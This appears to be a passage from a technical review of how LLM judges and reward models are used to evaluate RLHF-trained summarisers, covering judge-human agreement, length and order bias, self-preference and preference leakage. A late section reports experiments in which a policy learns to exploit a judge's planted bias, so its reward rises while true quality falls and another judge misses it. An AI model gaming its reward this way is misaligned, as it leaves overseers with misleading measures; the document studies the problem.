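$$W + \rho\, c_k\, s$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scorers' errors and $c_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ standard normal draws: 0.85 for three runs, 1.03 for four and 1.27 for six. Selecting by the reported measure means $\rho = 1$. A second scorer with correlated errors removes only part of the inflation. Using the same posts for both scorers would also raise $\rho$, because a policy that happens to do well on those posts would look good to both. Even with $\rho = 0$, the chosen run may have had a lucky random seed, so estimating how well the method usually works takes fresh runs.

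For the smaller policies, Ono and colleagues tried six settings each for Dr.GRPO and SignCert-PO, but only four for AdvPO and three for BSPO. With a standard error of 2 or 3 points, choosing from six settings rather than four favours SignCert-PO over AdvPO by less than a point, which is too little to explain its 13-point lead on Pythia 1B. SignCert-PO's six settings there differed by more than noise, ranging from 20.3% to 60.0%. But the worst did no better than Dr.GRPO, and it would be hard to know which setting to use without a gold scorer.

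Choosing the best of several settings may matter more for the larger policies. The team didn't tune Dr.GRPO's KL penalty for these, but they list six settings for SignCert-PO. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, Dr.GRPO averaged 63.6% over three seeds and SignCert-PO averaged 72.0%, a lead of 8.4 points with a standard error of about 4.5. If the six settings were equally good and each ran with three seeds, picking the highest-scoring one would by itself add about 3 points to SignCert-PO's figure.

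In a sweep with ten pairs per post, the six SignCert-PO settings, each run once, gave win rates between 66.8% and 77.9%, with an average of 71.2% and a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The maximum needs discounting because the best of the six would be expected to reach about 76% even if all had the same true win rate. The average is the safer estimate for SignCert-PO, and it is well above Dr.GRPO's 55.3%.

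Aouad and colleagues avoided this problem when choosing their learning rate, because they compared the RM's loss on comparisons from 64 prompts that they used for nothing else. But they chose $N$, the number of responses to select from, by the peak gold reward on the same 128 prompts whose peak they report. This probably inflates the reported peak only slightly, since neighbouring values of $N$ often select the same response and their average rewards rise and fall together. Choosing $N$ on half of the prompts and reporting the gold reward on the other half would remove the inflation.

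## How far the LLM judge can be trusted: the 2023 DPO experiments and later checks

An LLM judge is only useful as a check on a reward model if its verdicts follow human preference. Rafailov and colleagues tested this when they introduced DPO in 2023. They scored their summarisers with GPT-4, then asked volunteers to compare some of the same summaries. GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer about as often as two volunteers agreed with each other. But GPT-4's win rates differed from the volunteers' by up to 16 percentage points, and which of the two best summarisers ranked higher depended on how GPT-4's prompt was worded.

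### Two prompts for the same judge

For each verdict, GPT-4 received a Reddit post and two summaries in random order, wrote a sentence comparing them, and named the better one. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 had to choose the summary that better covered the most important points. The concise prompt added "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and a statement that a good summary is precise and concise. The team tried the concise prompt because, with the simple prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

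Under the concise prompt, the DPO policy beat the reference summaries on about 61% of test posts and a PPO policy on 57%. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which a model always writes its most probable next token. (Pandey and colleagues later trained their own DPO policy from the same SFT model, and their Mixtral judge gave it 60.3%, so two unrelated judges put DPO at about the same level.)

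The volunteers were mostly Stanford students and recent graduates in technical subjects. Twenty-four of them each compared 25 pairs of summaries. One summary in each pair came from PPO at temperature 0. The other came from DPO at temperature 0.25, the SFT model at 0.25, or PPO at temperature 1. The team chose these three to cover good, middling and poor summarisers. Two people judged each comparison with DPO or with PPO at temperature 1, and one person judged each comparison with SFT.

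| Against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT model | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Human win rate (%) | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-4 win rate, simple prompt (%) | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| GPT-4 win rate, concise prompt (%) | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| Human–human agreement (%) | 65 | – | 87 |
| GPT-4–human agreement, simple (%) | 70 | 77 | 86 |
| GPT-4–human agreement, concise (%) | 67 | 79 | 85 |

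People chose DPO over PPO 58% of the time, which is about 2.4 standard errors above 50% after allowing for two people having judged most of the pairs. GPT-4 chose DPO 47% of the time with the simple prompt and 54% with the concise one. On about 150 pairs, both GPT-4 figures are within two standard errors of 50%, so neither is enough by itself to establish a winner.

Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones. The volunteers had answered the exact question in the simple prompt, yet GPT-4 predicted their answers better when it was asked a different one. Choosing the prompt this way is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but it calibrates the judge to these volunteers and these policies, and the same prompt may not suit others.

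The team also chose the prompt using the same comparisons they cite to validate it, which may make it look slightly better than it is. They then reused it for news articles, changing only "forum post" to "news article". On those articles, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time, but the volunteers judged only Reddit summaries. The volunteers also didn't compare any policy with the reference summaries, so there is no human result to compare directly with the 61%.

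### Disagreements that cancel and disagreements that don't

The concise prompt gave a win rate for DPO closer to the human one, even though it agreed slightly less often with individual volunteers. This is possible because agreement depends on how many verdicts differ, while the gap between the two win rates depends only on how far those differences cancel out. Let $D$ be the share of judgements on which GPT-4 and the person disagree, and let $H$ and $J$ be DPO's win rates as judged by humans and by GPT-4. Then GPT-4 picks PPO at temperature 0 while the person picks DPO on a share $(D+H-J)/2$ of the judgements, and the reverse happens on $(D-H+J)/2$.

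| Comparison | Prompt | GPT-4 picks PPO at temperature 0, person picks the other (%) | The reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | simple | 20.5 | 9.5 |
| DPO | concise | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| SFT model | simple | 19.5 | 3.5 |
| SFT model | concise | 16 | 5 |
| PPO, temperature 1 | simple | 9 | 5 |
| PPO, temperature 1 | concise | 10 | 5 |

With the simple prompt, when GPT-4 disagreed with human raters in comparisons of DPO and PPO, it favoured PPO about twice as often as DPO. With the concise prompt, it disagreed slightly more often, but its disagreements were split almost evenly between the two. The concise prompt is therefore better for estimating DPO's win rate, but not for labelling individual pairs.

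In every row, the LLM judge still favours PPO at temperature 0 more than the human raters do. Length may be part of the reason, since PPO was trained against a reward model and reward models tend to overrate long summaries. If the judge has the same bias in comparisons with the reference summaries, PPO's 57% win rate is a little too high relative to DPO's 61%.

The rate at which people agree with each other is also an easier standard to meet than it sounds. Two volunteers can differ because either of them made an unusual choice. A judge that always returned the majority view would remove one of those two sources of disagreement, so it would agree with a random volunteer at least as often as two volunteers agree with each other. If two people agree 65% of the time, such a judge would agree with one person between 65% and 77% of the time, depending on how evenly disagreement is spread across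 the pairs of summaries. GPT-4's 67% and 70% are in this range, so it may have been close to the best possible judge or well short of it.

The higher agreement rates in the last column, 85% and 86%, are weaker evidence that the judge can be trusted than the rates in the other columns. People preferred PPO at temperature 0 to PPO at temperature 1 in 83% of those judgements, so a rule that always picked the temperature-0 summary would have agreed with them 83% of the time. Almost any judge will show high agreement on a validation set full of easy comparisons.

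Correcting a judge's win rate with its measured error rates is the usual remedy, and these results show how badly it can fail. On the DPO pairs, the concise prompt picked DPO on 68% of the judgements where the person did, and PPO on 65% of those where the person chose PPO. On the SFT pairs the corresponding rates are 63% and 91%. Someone who measured the first two rates and used them to correct the SFT model's 32% would compute

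$$\frac{0.32 - (1-0.65)}{0.68 + 0.65 - 1} \approx -0.09$$

or a win rate of about minus 9%, when the volunteers gave 43%. The correction needs error rates from the same comparison it is applied to, and collecting those means asking people to judge the summaries anyway.

### Length and order

Rafailov and colleagues give no figure for GPT-4's preference for length. The closest evidence is the effect of changing GPT-4's prompt, which raised the win rate by 7 points for DPO and 5 points for the SFT model, and lowered it by 1 point for PPO sampled at temperature 1. The change added an instruction about irrelevant details as well as a request for concision, so its effect can't be attributed to length bias alone.

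The usual corrections for length bias are prompting for concision and comparing policies at equal length. Both can remove real quality along with the bias, because a longer summary often contains more of the post. OpenAI's labellers also preferred longer summaries, so a judge with no preference for length would have disagreed with them.

The effect of summary order is easier to control. Suppose a judge picks whichever summary comes first on 20% of posts, and on the rest prefers the policy's summary 65% of the time. The policy's win rate is then 72% if its summary always comes first, 52% if it always comes second, and 62% if the order is random. Randomising the order stops it from favouring either side, but a fifth of the verdicts are still random, so a real 5-point lead between two policies shrinks to 4 points. Because each pair is judged only once, the results also can't show how often order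 decided the verdict.

Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted their judge twice per pair, once in each order. The policy won only if the judge chose its summary both times, and a split verdict counted as a tie. For the judge above, this method gives 52% wins, 20% ties and 28% losses. The share of ties shows how often the verdict depended on order (or on chance, if the judge samples its answers). But the reported win rate is 52% if ties count as zero and 62% if they count as half a win, so it isn't comparable with a win rate from random ordering unless the paper explains how it counts ties.

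Scoring summaries one at a time keeps their order from influencing the judge, but it also removes the direct comparison, which may matter when two summaries are close in quality.

### A check on 50 samples

Sidahmed and colleagues tested whether LoRA, which trains a small set of add-on weights, works as well as retraining the whole model. Their judge was PaLM 2 L. The policies and the comparison summaries both came from smaller PaLM 2 models, so any bias toward PaLM 2's style should partly cancel out. They checked the judge against human feedback on 50 samples.

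Fifty pairs are too few to measure agreement precisely. If the judge and the people had agreed on 39 of them, or 78%, the 95% interval would run from about 65% to 87%. Narrowing it to 3 percentage points either side would take around 730 pairs.

The width of the interval matters for small differences. If a judge agrees with people at a constant rate $a$, as the formula used for the BRAIn results assumes, each point of difference in judge win rate corresponds to $1/(2a-1)$ points of human preference, which is 1.4 points at $a = 0.87$ but 3.3 at $a = 0.65$. Fifty samples can't show whether the rate is constant, and for GPT-4 it clearly wasn't.

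On Reddit posts, the larger policies won 87% of the time with full training and 86.5% with LoRA. No plausible validation set could show which is better, and the paper sensibly treats them as equal. The smallest policies won 48.4% of the time with full training and 31.7% with LoRA. A gap that large is probably real even if the judge is mediocre, so the small validation set matters less.

The agreement that Huang and colleagues measured between their reward models and GPT-3.5 doesn't validate either scorer, because the two may share errors. Even a small check against human judgments can reveal shared errors that agreement between the models can't.

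### Five judges and human raters on the same datasets

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison with current models in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They collected summaries from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets, which include very long documents, sets of related documents and texts in many languages. For each sample, three crowd raters ranked the five model summaries and a human-written reference, and rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. The same five models then judged the summaries under the same protocol.

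Raters preferred the human summaries to the five models' summaries in 66% to 90% of comparisons, and judges did so in 70% to 95%. The two groups also broadly agreed on the reasons. Raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4's and Claude's on coherence. Judges also favoured the human summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but gave closer scores for coherence and conciseness, where several models matched or slightly beat the human writers.

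Liu and colleagues suggest that the judges' win rates are more extreme because judges apply the scoring instructions more uniformly than individual raters do. Averaging may also contribute, since each judge win rate comes from the averaged rankings of four judges. This removes much of the noise in any one judge's rankings and moves the win rate away from 50%. As with ensembles of RMs, averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the judges share.

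This result is good evidence that a panel of recent judges, asked about separate qualities, can reproduce a clear human preference. It is less informative about the DPO, RSO and BRAIn papers, which compare versions of a single model trained by different methods. The summaries from those versions may differ only slightly. Both the judges' and the raters' rankings of the five models changed from dataset to dataset.

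The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources than the models' summaries, and the judges still preferred them, so any preference these judges had for length was too weak to outweigh the difference in content. The DPO experiment used a GPT-4 model from March 2023, and the size of its bias may not hold for judges three years newer.

### Self-preference and missed errors

Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can also give higher scores to text that resembles their own output. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues left out each model's verdicts on its own summaries and averaged those of the other four judges. Including the self-judgements reversed the ranking of the human and model summaries for some combinations of model and quality.

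A reversal like that requires a fairly strong self-preference or a very close contest, because one judge in five can move the average by only a fifth of its difference from the others. If the other four judges put the human summaries 0.1 points ahead on average, the fifth would have to put its own summaries more than 0.4 points ahead to reverse the order, a difference of more than 0.5 points from the other judges' average.

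Excluding self-judgements doesn't deal with preferences that different models share. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* finds that summaries from all five models have a less varied vocabulary than the human ones and simpler sentences, and follow the source's order more closely. A judge from one company might well favour that common style in another company's summaries. Here such a bias would have worked against the human references, which won anyway. In a contest between a trained policy and a reference summary, it could raise the policy's win rate with every available judge. (A judge related to the source of the training labels raises a further problem.)

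Factual errors are harder to catch because a wrong statement can read well. In one of the DPO paper's dialogue examples, the prompt was "what is 7 plus 2". The DPO policy answered nine and added a long, invented explanation, while the reference answer was 11. GPT-4 chose the reference and called it "direct and accurate". In another example, GPT-4 correctly rejected a fluent but false account of why the United States entered the Second World War. Rafailov and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't give an error rate, but the first shows how a judge can reward brevity and miss a wrong answer.

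The usual correction is to break a summary into claims and check each one. Liu and colleagues ran four automatic tools that do this using external sources. The human summaries scored higher on all four, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, in line with the faithfulness ratings. These margins compare the writers, so they don't measure how many errors the judges missed.

The answer also depends on which evidence the team used to check claims. When they used only the source document, the human summaries on SciNews, a science-news dataset, scored below the models' average because the human writers had added background that wasn't in the source. Checking against external sources put the human summaries back in the lead. But the prompts for the other four datasets told the models not to add information, and a true addition that breaks this rule will still pass an external check. Outside sources are also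 mostly useless for a Reddit post about someone's first date, since the post is the only evidence of what happened.

### A reward model and a judge against the same human ratings

The strongest test of reward models and LLM judges would compare both with human ratings of the same summaries. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) does this for 1,600 summaries from SummEval, a benchmark with several human ratings per summary. The reward model is an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, which also developed the first gold scorer in the SignCert-PO experiments. The judge is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

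The researchers measured how much the average human rating rises when they give more weight to summaries that a scorer rates highly. Summary $i$, with score $r_i$, gets a weight proportional to $e^{t r_i}$, and a larger $t$ means stronger selection. This is the same reweighting that solves the KL-penalised training objective, applied to a fixed set of summaries. For a small KL divergence $d$, the rise in human rating is roughly

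$$\sqrt{2d}\;\rho\,\sigma$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scorer's ratings and people's, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the human ratings. Both scorers face the same $\sigma$, so the ratio of their gains is roughly the ratio of their correlations with people. The gains at $d = 0.10$, on summaries held out from the fitting of the paper's forecasts, were:

| Human rating | Gain with the Skywork RM | Gain with the Qwen judge |
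|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.079 | 0.097 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.067 | 0.087 |
| Fluency | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| Relevance | 0.079 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.067 | 0.082 |

Selecting by either scorer improved all four ratings, and the judge's average gain was 23% higher than the RM's. But the design favoured the judge, because the researchers asked it about each quality separately and averaged five scores for each answer, whereas the RM gave each summary one overall score that was used for all four qualities. Some of the judge's lead may come from being asked the same question as the human raters.

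The lead does not extend to judges in general. A GPT-4o judge gained an average of 0.068 on the same benchmark, almost the same as Skywork. In a companion test with slightly shortened articles, the gains were 0.067 for Skywork and 0.065 and 0.050 for two other RMs. Which RM or which judge was used therefore mattered about as much as whether it was an RM or a judge.

The companion test also fits a second term, proportional to $d$, that shows how quickly the gains flatten as selection gets stronger. For Skywork at $d = 0.10$, this term removes about 23% of the first-order gain in consistency and in fluency, about 7% in relevance, and none in coherence. Skywork's highest scores were thus a weaker sign of factual consistency than the overall correlation implies. This could be a ceiling effect, because a summary with the top consistency rating can't improve, and on some of SummEval's expert scales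 over 80% of summaries share the top rating.

Choi and colleagues trained no policy in this comparison and selected summaries only very weakly. Choosing the better of two random summaries amounts to about 0.19 nats, compared with the 0.10 used here, and OpenAI's final 2020 policies had moved more than 100 times as far. Good results over this small range may therefore not carry over to a heavily trained policy. The benchmark's summaries may also have been in either model's training data, which the researchers don't rule out.

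Even within the small range, training may not produce the gain that reweighting implies. In a separate experiment on general chat prompts, Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with DPO on pairs labelled by the Skywork RM, and used another RM in place of human raters. At an average KL divergence of about 0.04, the policy gained only half as much as direct reweighting by the Skywork scores did at the same divergence.

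## When the judge and the training signal share a source

A judge that generally agrees well with people can still overrate a policy whose training signal came from that judge or a closely related model. This problem has grown as language models have replaced human labellers, because the same model often supplies both the training labels and the evaluation judgements.

### From the same model to an unrelated one

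The judge and the training signal are most closely linked when the same model scores summaries during training and then judges the result. Slides from Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) describe a version called direct RLAIF, in which a general language model produces the reward directly. If that model also judged the finished policy, its win rate would be a training-RM win rate, even if it were labelled an LLM-judge win rate.

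More often, the language model labels pairs, an RM learns from the labels, and the policy trains against the RM, as in the SignCert-PO experiments that used GPT-4.1 Nano. If the same language model is also the judge, it can detect errors the RM introduced while learning from the labels, but not errors the RM inherited from the language model.

A judge from the same model family as the reward model may not have supplied any of the training labels. Sidahmed and colleagues used PaLM 2 for the reward models, the policies and the judge, so the link between them is shared pretraining. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, shared pretraining made reward models' errors more alike.

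An unrelated judge, such as Mixtral in the BRAIn experiment, has neither link to the training signal, but the two may still share common biases, such as a preference for longer summaries.

This order is only rough. In the RSO experiment, the gold RM agreed with the training RM, which had learned from the same human labels, rather than with the judge, which came from the same PaLM 2 family as the gold RM. Shared labels seem to have affected agreement more there than a shared model family did.

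### How a judge's taste reaches the policy

Suppose a judge prefers summaries that end with a request for advice, picking them over otherwise equal summaries 62% of the time. That is a lead of $b = 0.5$ on the Bradley-Terry scale. A reward model that learns this judge's labels accurately will add 0.5 to the score of every summary with such a request.

Because the best policy reweights the SFT model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, training multiplies the odds of such an ending by

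$$e^{b/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the factor is about 7.4. If 20% of the SFT model's summaries end with a request, the judge's mild preference for such endings raises that share to about 65% in the trained policy.

If the same judge compares the policy's summaries with equally good reference summaries, 20% of which end with a request, it will prefer the policy's about 55.5% of the time. A judge with no preference for requests would choose the policy's 50% of the time. This 5.5-point excess is larger than BRAIn's lead over DPO under Mixtral. Deterministic labels would increase it, because the judge would always pick the summary with the request when two summaries were otherwise equal, and the RM would learn a bonus larger than 0.5.

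Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, showed that an AI annotator's preferences transfer to a policy trained on its labels. On a helpfulness task, the policy's responses averaged about 120 tokens with the original instructions. The average fell to about 90 when the researchers told the annotator to prefer helpful and short responses, and to about 40 when they changed "short" to "very short". Human ratings of quality also fell, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and then 3.26, barely above the SFT model's 3.19. The researchers chose this preference deliberately, but one that nobody had noticed would presumably reach the policy in the same way.

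### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on data from a source related to the judge. They used general chat questions, not summaries, so the effect sizes may not carry over to TL;DR.

In one experiment, researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The students started as base models without instruction tuning, so they would not already have another model's style. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

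For students A and B, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_A - v_A}{w_A + v_A} + \frac{w_B - v_B}{w_B + v_B}\right)$$

where $w_A$ is the win rate that student A gets from the model that taught it, and $v_A$ is the one it gets from the other student's teacher. If there are no ties and the students are evenly matched on average, the score is simply the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student. A score of 23.6% then means that a student wins 61.8% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38.2% with the other.

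The table gives results for Mistral 7B students, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the sources of training data.

| Judge's link to the training data | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Judge's student wrote them, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| Judge's student wrote them, new prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
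| Judge is from the same series as the writer | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Judge is from an older series of the same family | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Judge only labelled pairs, for DPO | 7.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Leakage was nearly as strong when a student's training data came from another student trained on the judge's answers, rather than from the judge itself. It was much weaker with a judge from an older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo or Gemini 1.0 Pro). Some of that drop may be because the older judges were less consistent, since random verdicts pull every win rate towards 50% and so lower the leakage score.

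The last row is the most relevant to preference-trained summarisers, because its judge supplied labels but wrote none of the text. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on human-written data, then sampled two responses to each prompt from it and had each large model choose between them. The average leakage was 5.2%, less than a quarter of what it was when the judge wrote the answers. If we treat the two judges' verdicts as independent, the standard error is about 2 points, so the effect is probably real but could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

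*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* reports that plain supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers outperformed existing pipelines that train on AI feedback. If the judge is GPT-4 or a closely related model, some of that advantage could be leakage, because a judge tends to favour a model fine-tuned on its text more than one trained on its labels.

Using the same model as teacher and judge didn't always produce leakage. When the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average scores were −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the students based on Qwen2.5 14B. All the large scores, from 16.4% to 27.9%, came from pairs that included Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may write so much alike that neither judge saw much difference between their students, though this is a guess.

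The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing. GPT-4o was right 41% of the time when given one response and 52% when given a pair. A small trained classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the leakage score between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, with a newer Gemini model as judge. Asking a judge whether it recognises a text is a poor test for leakage, because the judge can respond to a style it can't identify.

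### Online AI feedback on TL;DR

Guo and colleagues used different models for training and judging on TL;DR. At each step of their method, the current policy writes two summaries of a post, an AI annotator chooses one, and DPO updates the policy on that pair. The policy therefore always trains on summaries it would currently write, unlike in DPO on a fixed dataset. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, and the annotator was the much larger PaLM 2-L. They chose Gemini Pro as the judge to reduce the risk of reward hacking.

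The judge was not fully separate from the annotator. Google made all three models, Gemini Pro received the same style of prompt as the annotator, and the policies for human evaluation were selected partly by its win rates on development posts. This makes the human ratings a useful check. Gemini Pro chose the online policy's summaries over those of a DPO policy trained on the existing human pairs 82% of the time. Human raters preferred the online policy's summaries 64% of the time, preferred the DPO policy's 8% of the time and called the rest ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the online policy's human win rate was 78%.

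The exact percentages fit 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses out of 91 comparisons, so the human sample may have been small, but with a margin this wide it hardly matters. In a four-way comparison, the raters also chose the online policy's summaries 58% of the time, and no other policy's more than 7%. The online policy wrote longer summaries, but its average ratings were still higher among summaries of similar length.

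Replacing the outside judge with PaLM 2-L, the annotator, led to the same conclusion about online and offline DPO. The judge's closeness to the training signal did not visibly distort the ranking in this case, probably because the real difference between the two methods was so large.

The judge is harder to trust on smaller differences. When PaLM 2-XS replaced PaLM 2-L as the annotator, Gemini Pro preferred the resulting policy to offline DPO 36% of the time, a clear loss. Human raters gave the two policies average scores of 3.41 and 3.46, which is close to a draw.

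Removing the RM also changes what the policy learns. Guo and colleagues trained another online DPO policy with labels from the fixed RM they had used for RLAIF. This policy won less than 30% of comparisons judged by Gemini Pro against the policy trained with direct PaLM 2-L labels. They attribute this to the RM failing to generalise as the policy's summaries changed, and expect this to be less of a problem with a general language model.

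### Training a policy to win comparisons

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos and colleagues (2023) made the win rate the training objective. Their preference model takes two summaries as input and returns the probability that the first is better. The goal of training is a policy that no other policy can beat under that model, subject to a KL penalty. They trained with a T5X-XL preference model and used PaLM 2 Large as a separate judge.

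They had a reason to avoid ordinary RMs. Suppose three readers score summaries A, B and C as follows:

| Reader | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Suppose three readers each rank summaries A, B and C consistently, but two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that gives each summary one score can't represent this cycle. The best it can do is score all three equally and predict 50% for comparisons on which readers split 67% to 33%.

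The paper also proves that whenever a Bradley-Terry RM can't fit the preferences exactly, the best RM depends on which policy generated the training pairs. The best RM for the SFT model's summaries may therefore be wrong for the trained policy's, even if readers' preferences haven't changed and the RM had unlimited data. This means an RM trained on a judge's verdicts can disagree with that judge even without reward hacking.

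In practice, little may be lost by giving each summary a single score. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that compares summaries in pairs, on 1,000 sets of three TL;DR summaries. The best fit using one score per summary differed from PairRM's preference probabilities by 3.1 percentage points on average, and only 1.4% of the sets formed a cycle.

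They worried mainly that a policy might rely on narrow preferences that the training judge could easily have got wrong, so they trained policies against an adversary that can shift the judge's preferences within a budget $\rho$. A larger $\rho$ guards against larger errors. The baseline, Nash-MD, takes the training judge's preferences as given.

The two training judges were PairRM and a Bradley-Terry reward model built on DistilBERT, a small older language model. The Bradley-Terry model matched human choices on 72% of validation pairs. Three outside models then compared each robust policy with the baseline on 1,000 TL;DR posts, and the table gives the robust policies' win rates.

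| Training judge | Policy's starting model | $\rho$ | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (%) | Gemma 4 31B (%) | Nemotron 3 Nano (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.01 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 49.2 |
| PairRM | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.05 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 73.2 |
| DistilBERT RM | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.01 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 76.4 |
| DistilBERT RM | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.05 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 56.8 |
| DistilBERT RM | Gemma 2 2B | 0.01 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 46.2 |
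| DistilBERT RM | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 58.3 |

The 95% intervals extend about 3 points on either side of each result. Judged by these intervals, 13 of the 18 results are wins for the robust policy, four are ties and one is a loss. Ahmed and colleagues say that the robust policies also improved on the training judges' measure, so in the five results without a win, an outside judge's scores don't confirm the gain measured by the training judge.

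The outside judges also disagree with each other about how much protection is best. Among the PairRM policies, DeepSeek's win rate is 8 points higher with $\rho = 0.01$, while Nemotron's is 24 points higher with $\rho = 0.05$. Both differences are well beyond sampling error. With the DistilBERT RM and the same starting model, the pattern reverses, so DeepSeek's win rate is higher with $\rho = 0.05$ and Nemotron's is higher with $\rho = 0.01$. A researcher with only one outside judge would have chosen a different $\rho$ depending on which judge they used.

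Bias towards a model family probably explains little of this. The DeepSeek judge is built on a Qwen model and Gemma 4 is related to Gemma 2, but both policies in each comparison started from the same model, so any such bias should mostly cancel out. Summary order is a more plausible cause. The paper describes the prompt as putting the robust policy's summary first, but its printed examples put it second. If the order was fixed, a judge's bias towards one position could account for part of each win rate.

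### Language models as the reward

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a policy is trained against an LLM judge on instruction-following and health questions. In rubric-based training, a language model grades each response against a written list of criteria, and the grade is the reward.

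An ordinary judge's biases are hard to separate from its good judgement, so the team planted known ones. The reward in each run was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary grade, $b$ is 1 if the response shows the planted feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. The policy was Qwen3 4B and the judge Qwen3.5 27B. The researchers could watch the two scores separately, as Gao and colleagues had done with a small RM and a gold scorer.

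In six of the eight settings, the reward kept rising while the clean grade levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy never learned to exploit the planted bias. The three runs with reward hacking also got worse on an outside instruction-following benchmark, ending between 23.7 and 27.3. The starting model scored 31.7, and ordinary rubric training raised this to 33.3.

The policy began exploiting a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to accompany good answers. Exploitation began after step 460 when the odds of the feature were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, and between steps 68 and 116 when the odds were roughly equal. A summariser would probably exploit a bias towards length early, since a longer summary often covers more of the post.

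Another judge may not detect the problem. The run that fell to 23.7 scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model to compare answers, while the run with no planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favoured behaviours the policy had learned from the biased reward.

These experiments show that a capable judge does not protect against overoptimisation once its grade becomes the reward. They can't show how biased ordinary judges are, because the researchers chose the biases and the size of the bonus. The clean grade also comes from a language model, so it carries whatever biases that model already had.

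### Shared aims and shared errors

A useful judge scores summaries on roughly the qualities that training was meant to improve, so it should often agree with a good RM. For this reason, a judge should not be chosen to differ from the training signal as much as possible. A judge that gave higher scores to summaries with fewer commas would have errors independent of any RM's, but its verdicts would be useless.

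In some experiments, the judge and the training signal are even more closely linked by design. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 writes plans for alignment research and also acts as the reward model, while Claude Opus 4.5 provides expert feedback. The aim is to get as close as possible to the result of training directly on Opus's scores while using far fewer of them. Opus is the right judge for testing that aim, but the test doesn't show whether Opus is a good judge of research plans.

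A judge should not share the training signal's mistakes. One way to keep the judge's aim the same but change which errors it makes is to give a different model the same instructions, roughly as Guo and colleagues did with Gemini Pro. But written instructions don't fully specify the aim. Ahmed and colleagues asked all three of their outside judges to consider accuracy, coherence, conciseness and helpfulness, and the judges still weighed these differently.

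In one of their posts, a man just out of a relationship asks whether girls like romance. The baseline's summary gives only the question, while the robust policy's adds that he is romantic himself. Nemotron preferred the shorter summary and the other two judges preferred the fuller one, and both preferences are reasonable.

In another post, a woman complains about her boyfriend, who has told her they should break up. The baseline's summary says she wants to break up. Nemotron and Gemma marked this as false, but DeepSeek wrongly labelled it a fair inference and preferred that summary. A training RM with the same weakness would have rewarded the false summary, and judging with DeepSeek would not have revealed the mistake.

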